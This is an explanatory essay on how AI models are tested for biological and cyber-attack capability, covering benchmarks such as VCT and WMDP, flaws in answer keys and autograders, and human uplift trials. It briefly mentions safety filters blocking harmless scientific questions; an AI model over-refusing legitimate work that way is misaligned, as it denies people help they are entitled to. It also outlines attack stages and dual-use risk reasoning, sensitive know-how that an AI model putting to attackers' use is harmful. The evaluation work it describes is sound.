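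Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on VCT, even though they answered questions in their own sub-areas. Scores are low partly because the test-taker has to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect one. If each question had five statements, for example, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible selections, so blind guessing would get the right answer about 3% of the time. An expert who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

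SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model a score of about 61%. On the same assumptions, the model would have judged about 91% of individual statements correctly (0.906⁵ ≈ 0.61). It is clearly ahead of the experts, but its lead is much smaller on individual statements (91% against 74%) than on whole questions (61% against 22%).

The questions are also so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Experts may therefore have lost some marks because they disagree with the answer key, which only an audit of the key could settle. The expert baseline also varies slightly between publications, from 21.6% in SecureBio's latest chart to 21.1% in Reflection, which counts only the questions without images. These differences matter little because the leading models score around 60%.

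OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid testing models on public protocols. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out procedures they had personally used, and if a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each procedure, each based on a mistake in carrying it out and describing the failed result. After independent experts reviewed the material, the benchmark contained 52 protocols and 156 questions.

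A model can't have memorised these protocols unless they leaked, which is a real improvement. But the question writer still plants a single, known error. In laboratory work, several things may be wrong at once, and nobody has written a clear description of the symptoms.

For comparison, OpenAI had 12 PhD experts answer the questions, and it uses their 80th-percentile score as an indicator of concern. This threshold is explicit and more demanding than the average expert's score. With only 12 people, though, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so it depends heavily on two or three individuals. Recruiting one more outstanding troubleshooter could change it noticeably.

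Some evidence suggests that troubleshooting differs from book knowledge. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss model extra training in biology, including material aimed at debugging protocols. The model became very good at long written questions about biological expertise but still fell short of experts at debugging. This gap would be surprising if both kinds of test measured only general biological knowledge.

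The table shows what scores on the four tests can support. None of them is evidence about hands-on skill or access to a laboratory.

| Test | What a high score supports | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | The model recognises correct facts about biology or chemistry | It might find the same facts with a search tool |
| ProtocolQA | The model notices planted errors in standard procedures | It might help somebody who has the correct protocol |
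| VCT | The model can diagnose practical virology problems from a description | It might know most of each answer, since partial knowledge earns nothing |
| TroubleshootingBench | The model can diagnose planted errors in unfamiliar procedures | It might do better if it could ask the user questions |

Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. In its GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI concluded that the model was High but not Critical in the "Biological and Chemical" domain, but all six tests listed under that heading concern biology. The card includes a chemistry test, on designing medicines, but as a measure of beneficial ability. The eight tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) are also all biological. Even if OpenAI has good reasons to think biology is the greater danger, concluding that a model falls below a chemical threshold requires evidence about chemistry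 or an argument that the biological results carry over to it.

### Answers that the options give away

The correct option in a multiple-choice question is often the longest, perhaps because the writer had to qualify it until it was strictly true. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option was correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. With four options per question, the figure would be about 25% if length were unrelated to correctness. Somebody who knew no biology could therefore score 42% by always choosing the longest option.

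The options "All of the above" and "Both A and B" were also correct most of the time. Gemma, a small Google model, tended to choose them whatever the other options were. It chose "All of the above" even when the researchers listed that option first, where it referred to nothing.

The researchers then took 172 questions that Gemma had answered most reliably, choosing the right option in all 24 possible orders, and removed the question text, leaving only the options. Gemma still chose the right option in every order for 39 of the 172, and in at least 20 of the 24 orders for 72 (42%).

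*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology out of a model's training data, has the most complete measurement of how often models can answer WMDP's biology questions without seeing the questions. The researchers showed three models only the answer options. All three models chose the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions (one in 64). The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "Robust" version of the test.

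Not all of those 405 questions are necessarily bad. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that can't see the question might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and use its knowledge of recycling to answer. To distinguish these cases, *BenchMarker* has models guess the missing question as well as the answer, and counts the item as flawed only if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question. The 405 questions were not checked this way, so they probably include some that the models answered through knowledge of biology. The remaining 868 may also contain cues that a newer model could exploit.

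Cues to the correct answer, such as its being the longest option, are relatively harmless when a low score is used to reassure people, since a model that fails despite them probably doesn't know much. They are a serious problem when a developer treats a high score as evidence of dangerous knowledge. They also distort tests of safeguards. If developers removed all of a model's hazardous knowledge, it could still score well above the 25% expected from random guessing by picking the longest option, and the safeguard would look weaker than it was.

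SecureBio has since revised VCT to make such shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so it probably wasn't relying much on cues in the old one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the revised questions could also be easier or harder for other reasons.

### Marking written answers

Requiring written answers removes multiple-choice options and their cues, but the answers then have to be marked, often by another AI model called an autograder. The autograder receives the question, the answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should contain, and returns a mark. It does not need to solve the problem itself, but it has to recognise when a differently worded answer means the same thing.

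Troubleshooting questions are hard to grade. A correct solution that the question writer never thought of will look wrong when compared with the reference answer. A response that lists ten possible causes may include the right one by luck, but it would be far less useful in a laboratory than a response that identified the cause directly. A rubric therefore has to specify how many guesses a response can make and still earn credit.

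The obvious way to check the grader is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers without seeing its marks. Ho and Berg noticed that OpenAI had revised the grader for one of its o3 tests several times using expert feedback. This is sensible, but readers also need to know how well the final grader agreed with experts on answers that were not used in the revisions.

Overall agreement can be a misleading figure. If a model gets only 10% of the answers right, a grader that fails every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time. It is more useful to know two error rates: *a*, the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and *b*, the share of right answers that it fails. If the model's true score is *t*, the reported score will be about

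*t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

Suppose a grader marks 10% of correct answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers correct. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly will appear to score 34%, and one that answers 80% correctly will appear to score 74%, so the difference between them shrinks from 50 points to 40. A threshold at 33% would flag the weaker model only because of marking errors. Readers can correct for these errors if the developer publishes both error rates.

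Changing the format also changes what a score means. SecureBio wrote VCT for use with one correct option, several correct options, or written answers marked against a rubric. According to Ho and Berg, models scored lower on the version with several correct options than on either of the others. Converting a test to written answers therefore doesn't always make it harder, and a score in one format isn't comparable with an expert baseline in another.

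### What developers reported in 2025

When Ho and Berg surveyed eight developers in June 2025, automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological dangers but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

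They also found that readers could rarely compare models except on the public benchmarks, because each company kept its other tests private. On those benchmarks, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023. By mid-2025 they scored clearly above experts on most of them, and WMDP and the commonly used parts of LAB-Bench were largely saturated.

VCT was the exception, although Anthropic had described it as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%, by o3. They were right that a test could still distinguish between models when the top score was this far below the maximum. But Anthropic's description makes more sense when a developer is arguing that its model is safe because it knows less than an expert, since the test can no longer support that argument once the model passes the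 baseline.

### The tests in use in late 2026

AI models now routinely outscore experts on written questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (July 2026) found that OpenAI's model outscored every individual human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. One of these, World-Class Bio, requires written answers about facts that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

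Scores no longer rise on every test. Compared with earlier models, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on VCT and on a test about human pathogens, but worse on World-Class Bio and on a test of molecular biology. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct jump in ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer. This is reasonable when the aim is to measure knowledge, but if a model refuses the hardest questions most often, its score will overstate its knowledge.

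Developers have responded to saturation by writing harder questions and by changing the task. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai said that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated" and that VCT was limited because it covers only a single exchange with the model. SecureBio has therefore built tests for AI agents. In ABC-Bench, for example, the agent writes scripts or protocols for a biological task, and SecureBio has checked some of the results in a laboratory. These checks give much better evidence than a quiz score of whether the instructions work, at least when SecureBio's own staff follow them.

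OpenAI has made a similar shift but kept its older tests. The October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 still lists written-answer ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, alongside newer tests in which the model predicts experimental outcomes. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks using raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Scientists choose their clearest images for publication, and a beginner's results are unlikely to be as clear.

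The GPT-6.2 system card contains several new evaluations besides Bio-Probe, the small hypothesis-prediction test. One is EUREKA-Bench, in which the model has to develop new computational methods for predicting biological results, such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades the accuracy of the predictions and the novelty of the method separately. Novelty is much harder to grade than accuracy, which is easy to check against results the model hasn't seen. Grading them separately at least prevents an original but useless method from getting a good overall score.

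Another evaluation, by Sequitur Research, comes closer to the physical work. The model ran a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality, using three harmless organisms. It had to design experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes, with no help once it had started. But the simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, so the test leaves out the obstacle that sceptics consider most important. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for concern on this test.

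OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether the model would volunteer dangerous ideas. They tested a version without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. They found that the model was weak at combining known concepts into new threats. Only two experts took part, but the result is fairly reassuring about an amateur typing vague questions. It is much weaker evidence about a skilled user who knows what to ask for, because the experts deliberately held back their own knowledge.

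None of these tests has the long record of published scores that made the old benchmarks easy to compare. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and the laboratory simulation exploratory, so they can't yet replace a saturated test in an argument that a model is safe.

### The sceptics' case

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Sceptics think this gap is very large, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes their case most fully.

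Peppin and colleagues describe a biological attack as a chain that runs from a harmful intention through an idea and a working biological agent to its release. Information matters mostly near the start. The later steps take specialist training, materials and a good laboratory, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They also stress that AI should be compared with what people can already find on the internet. The early human trials that made this comparison had found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that researchers should study the whole chain instead of testing knowledge alone.

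Suppose that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the information right, a 10% chance of managing the practical work and a 10% chance of obtaining what the work requires. If these are independent, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. A model that always gave correct information would raise it to 1%. This result can support either concern or scepticism, because the risk would be five times as great but the attack would still fail 99% of the time. If the attacker could already get all the information from the internet, the model would not increase the chance of success.

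But the steps may not be independent. Advice on why an experiment failed might also make someone more likely to succeed at the practical work, and VCT and TroubleshootingBench are meant to measure this kind of help. Ho and Berg add that expert virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles. They think sceptics who emphasise tacit knowledge should take high scores on these tests at least somewhat seriously, because not all tacit knowledge is physical.

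The sceptics' evidence is also dated. It came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and Peppin and colleagues did not claim that it would hold for later ones. Their comparison with the internet looks weaker after the March 2026 trial, in which novices with AI models clearly outscored those with only a search engine. The argument about later steps in the chain is much stronger, because no score on a written test can refute it.

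High scores may do little to convince the sceptics, but low scores are still reassuring, as Ho and Berg argue, if they reflect what the model can do. On one of the tests that Wallace and colleagues used, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. That score is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its knowledge, and anyone can download and modify the model's weights.

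Wallace and colleagues also show how low scores can be used to reassure. After extra training in biology, gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all of OpenAI's biology tests except one, on which it scored one point higher. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The low scores are more convincing because the testers had tried hard to raise them through the extra training. But the comparison is reassuring only if o3 itself was safe, and OpenAI had not explained how it reached that conclusion.

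These tests mostly can't provide this kind of reassurance about the strongest models of late 2026, because those models beat the experts on VCT and on SecureBio's other knowledge tests. A developer that thinks such a model would not help an amateur needs other evidence.

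## Trials of how much AI helps people

Human uplift studies are the most direct way to learn whether a model would help an amateur. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran one in a real laboratory with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models made no significant difference to how many of them finished the main tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly fourfold gain among novices who worked on a computer. These results can both be right because the trials differed in almost every way other than their subject.

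### Designing a trial

An uplift trial needs groups that differ only in whether they can use the model. If participants chose their own group, those who picked AI might also be more motivated or better with computers. Active Site therefore assigned participants at random, 77 to a group with the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

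The participants stand in for the attacker in the threat model. Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They resemble science students with little laboratory practice more than members of the public or trained virologists. An attacker would probably be more determined than these participants, who worked for an hourly wage and a bonus.

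What counts as uplift depends on what the control group may use. If the controls had nothing, even a good textbook would seem to provide dangerous uplift. Active Site let them use search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube, but blocked AI tools, including the summaries that now appear above search results. Four of the 76 controls admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Neither group could send email or post on forums. A real attacker could ask strangers questions under some pretext, so the trial may overstate how useful AI is.

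The task has to resemble the dangerous one without being dangerous. Active Site's five tasks together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials for one task were incompatible with those for the next, so nobody could end up with a hazardous product. Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick supplies from a list that included useless ones. The task should also be hard enough that AI can make a difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because people can already do an easy task without help. But if the task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it with AI either, the trial will also show little difference between the groups.

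Participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try, but the people who judge their work don't have to know. In the Active Site trial, participants submitted samples under secret codes and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups, so the staff who measured them could not tell which group each came from. Without this precaution, called blinding, a researcher who expected AI to help might judge its users' work more leniently.

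Researchers also have to say in advance what would count as success. Otherwise, with five tasks and several ways of scoring each, they could find a favourable comparison in almost any results. Hong and colleagues pre-registered their trial by filing the plan with an independent registry before participants started. Their primary outcome, the measure on which the main conclusion rests, was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They counted everyone assigned to a group, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, because the people who give up may differ between the groups.

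After the trial, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of what they had planned, because they had given participants too little material to expect more. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning which participants had been given AI, so they couldn't have known which group would benefit. This is reassuring because such changes can be used to rescue a disappointing result, and especially because one of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI developers.

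### What the novices managed

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79. These numbers are so small that the ratio would have been 0.99 if one fewer person in the internet group had finished.

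The table gives the ratio for each outcome, with values above 1 favouring the AI group. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
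| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wide enough to be statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it excludes the people who dropped out and is one of several that Hong and colleagues made.

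Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI increased success on a typical task 1.42-fold, and that the probability that AI helps is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is more useful for suggesting what to test next than for determining whether AI helps.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. More of the AI group than of the other group reached each step, except the completion of the DNA task. These 21 leads are not independent evidence, because a group that gets more people started on a task will usually be ahead at several of its later steps too.

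### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if AI made no difference. These results would not be surprising at all in that case, but the trial was so small that they would not be very surprising even if AI had doubled the success rate.

Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With around 150 people, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, which is called its power. The real success rates were far lower, and at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

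The trial still rules out a fivefold increase, since the top of the interval, 2.62, is well below that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and Anthropic used it as its threshold for Claude Opus 4. The interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so a gain of 15 points is hard to reconcile with the data.

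*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends making this kind of argument formally, through equivalence testing. Researchers state beforehand the largest effect they would accept as harmless, and claim safety only if the data rule out a larger one. Choosing that limit requires a judgment about risk as well as statistics. If a thousand people attempted these tasks, a gain of 6.9 percentage points would mean 69 more successes, and a developer would have to decide whether that is tolerable.

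Smaller trials are even less conclusive. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. On the first attempt, three of them finished, compared with one of the five without AI. That difference could be due to chance. If four of the ten would have finished whatever tools they had, dividing the ten at random would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time.

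After a second attempt, the totals were four of five with AI and three of five without, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in three cases with AI and two without. Staff had also helped anyone who got stuck, so it is hard to say what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot could not give a statistically significant result. They think trials like this should focus on recording how people use AI. In their early sessions, for example, one version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Such observations can help explain a result, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is.

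### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology problems, including questions from VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and film answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

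Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a roughly 3.4-fold increase (17 / 5). Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The gain is large by either measure, and the interval around the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, which would mean no difference.

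The novices scored 27.7% on VCT with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists had scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had up to 90 minutes. Some of the novices had also tested language models before, so they may have been better than most people at getting answers out of them.

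Each of the ten people alternated between the two conditions, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But ten people are still a narrow sample, and a different ten might have gained more or less.

One of the eight sets, a long virology task, showed no benefit. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the main scientific paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where AI helps most, finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only weak evidence. But it fits the general point about control groups, since a gain over people with a search engine may disappear when the comparison is with people who already have the right document.

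### Explaining the difference

The simplest explanation is that a model can answer a written question by itself but can't grow cells. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while novices using AI scored 42.2%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends adding a condition in which the AI works alone, so that readers can see when people are mostly passing on its answers, as they seem to have done in much of this study. If so, the fourfold figure mostly reflects the models' own ability, which written tests had already measured, with some loss because people didn't always use the answers well. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with AI beat the best model alone by 27.8% to 21.1%.

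Novices in a laboratory also have to notice that something has gone wrong and explain it to the model. Active Site's participants took a four-hour course on using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video of someone doing the work is easier to copy than a description.

The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a re-analysis of the Active Site trial that SecureBio and the research institute RAND published in November 2026. The re-analysis drew on participants' conversations with the models. Its finding fits the results for the separate tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, for which the models supplied usable step-by-step instructions, but not at assembling DNA, where Hong and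 colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models' advice had become more accurate since mid-2025. If bad advice was part of the problem, and not just a lack of hands-on skill, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models could come out differently. This is a reason to run the trial again, but they did not test whether novices given the better advice would finish the tasks.

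Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue, from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells, which people had thought difficult to learn without a mentor. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even in a laboratory that had been equipped for them. Whether they lacked skill or knowledge, the barrier was still substantial in 2025.

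### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*): 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The virologists may have underestimated how hard their work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

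People have taken these forecasts as evidence that AI helped less than expected. That is true in absolute terms, since the median forecast implied about 21 successes in the AI group and there were four. But the two medians also imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate (27 / 12 = 2.25), and the trial does not exclude a ratio of that size. The forecasters clearly underestimated how difficult the tasks were for people with AI, but it is much less certain that they were wrong about the relative benefit of AI.

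Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that human activity would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, because the trial tested one kind of actor using models that were already out of date.

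The forecasters would react more strongly to a clear positive result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would only about double their estimate. This may be partly because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and helping novices would do little to change the chance of a leak from a professional laboratory.

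They did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. These numbers look low if the models' advice has already improved as much as the SecureBio and RAND analysis suggests, but they had been too optimistic about AI the first time.

### Would a real attacker do better or worse?

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. One is that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate how much AI would help real attackers.

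There are good reasons to suspect that the trial understates how much AI could help an attacker. The sessions came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while an attacker could take years. Many participants were slow to learn how to use the models, and other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial's result depends on both the model's abilities and its users' skill, and people are likely to get better at using a model even if the model stays the same.

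Other features of the trial could make AI look more useful than it is. The developers' safety filters were off, so the models answered requests that the public versions might have blocked. Active Site also simplified some tasks, especially the DNA work, and never asked participants to combine the steps into one project.

The ready-made laboratory could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to acquire equipment and supplies, a step that might stop most amateurs no matter how good their advice was. But a model might be good at helping people plan and equip a laboratory, and the trial could not detect that kind of help.

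The choice of novices is harder to assess. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist knows what to ask and is more likely to spot a bad answer. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* guesses that the first people to misuse AI in this way will be those who could almost have managed without it. If that is right, a trial with novices gives a late warning, because people with some training may benefit long before novices start to succeed.

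The case for studying novices is that they are so numerous. Peppin and colleagues mention an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills and access to make a biological weapon. If one person in a million wanted to make one, that group would contain 0.03 such people on average, while the other eight billion or so would contain about 8,000. A tiny improvement for novices could then matter more than a large one for specialists. The calculation assumes that specialists are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause harm, and it leaves out people with intermediate skills, such as biology graduates and laboratory technicians. They are probably the most important group to study next, because they far outnumber specialists and are much more capable than novices.

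The Active Site trial provides little evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how AI affected participants' success at growing cells, but they had deliberately recruited people with hardly any experience. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 included experts but tested written answers rather than laboratory work.

Righetti also concludes that trials with experts will be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and if the worry is that AI could help them invent something new, researchers have no established procedure to mark their work against. Experts also differ so much in ability that two random groups might not be comparable unless they were large. Each expert could instead do one task with AI and a similar one without it, as Zhang's ten novices did. The researchers would then need pairs of equally difficult tasks, and they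 would have to vary the order, since people may do better the second time because they have practised.

### Where trials rank as evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are the easiest to produce and the least convincing. Tests of the models, from multiple-choice questions to simulated research, are stronger. Trials that measure success in a real laboratory are stronger still, and an actual attack or near miss would be the strongest evidence. Even an attack might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to work out whether it could have happened without AI.

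This ranking should take account of the quality of the evidence as well as its type. SecureBio itself considers trials with around ten people hardly better than anecdotes, and considers the Active Site trial the only one so far that is large enough. It also warns that a slightly wrong choice of participants, task or duration can produce a false negative, which people then read as "no risk" even though the trial could not have detected the risk. A well-made written test on which a model fails badly may therefore be better evidence of safety than a weak trial with no significant result. By the same standard, the claim that inexperience is a weak barrier still belongs mostly in the lowest tier, however experienced the people who make it are.

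According to SecureBio, costs rise steeply from the second tier to the third, from tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a benchmark to millions for a good trial. Righetti partly disagrees. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial also took a team of four more than a year, and Righetti thinks people who can organise such a study are scarcer than money. Both are partly right, because a benchmark can cost as much to create as a trial but very little to rerun on a new model, while repeating a trial requires new participants.

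Timing is a more serious difficulty. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Righetti therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model.

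A model could then be on sale for months before a trial showed it was dangerous. Righetti accepts this only if the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. For a model with published weights, the evidence would have to come before release.

SecureBio proposes connecting the slow trials with the quick tests by looking for "correlates of uplift", similar to the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Researchers would find where AI helped or misled people in a trial, then look for test questions that measure the same ability. The re-analysis of the Active Site conversations is a start on this work. If a new model no longer makes the mistakes that hindered participants, its developer should be less willing to rely on the old result.

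*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a more ambitious version, an equation that predicts uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ

Here *U* is the uplift, each *B* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. This equation would be very useful, but estimating the weights requires many trials on comparable tasks, and there is only one large laboratory trial. Desai and colleagues also found that scores on capability benchmarks tend to rise together, so even with more trials it would be hard to tell which benchmark predicts uplift. For now, matching particular mistakes to particular test questions is more realistic.

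Righetti advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial proves that a model is dangerous, because safeguards such as filters for dangerous biology requests can take months to develop. Starting early also gives companies time to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that the filters block. Righetti also advises them to think in advance about which trial results should lead them to switch the safeguards on.

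## Tests of cyber-attack ability

Cyber tests can come much closer to real misuse than biology tests. A practice computer can run the same software as a real one, and an AI agent can carry out the attack itself, so testers don't need a laboratory or novices who follow the model's advice. If the agent breaks in, it has done something very similar to the harmful act. A reviewer still has to check how the target differed from a real one and whether the agent actually broke in.

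### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers rarely get what they want by breaking into just one computer. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI attackers by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), gets in somewhere (initial access) and secures a stable presence there (a foothold). They then obtain passwords or other credentials, gain administrator privileges, and move to more important machines (lateral movement). The last stage is the objective, typically control of the whole network.

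In a practice network, an agent can usually fail any number of times without being stopped. A real company may have software on each computer that blocks suspicious programs, and a security operations centre whose staff watch for alerts and can disconnect a machine. Suppose each attempt at some stage of an attack has a 10% chance of working. An agent that tries up to 20 times with nobody watching has about an 88% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9²⁰). If each failed attempt also has a 20% chance of alerting staff who end the attack, the agent's chance falls to about 36%, even with no limit on attempts.

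Practice networks are easier to attack than real ones in some ways but harder in others. Real networks contain forgotten machines and people who fall for tricks, and many organisations neglect basic security.

### Puzzles, real flaws and whole networks

Most capture-the-flag tasks began as puzzles for human competitions, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. A computer can check the flag instantly, which makes it practical to run hundreds of tasks, but each puzzle tests only a technique or two. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Ghanem explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers face.

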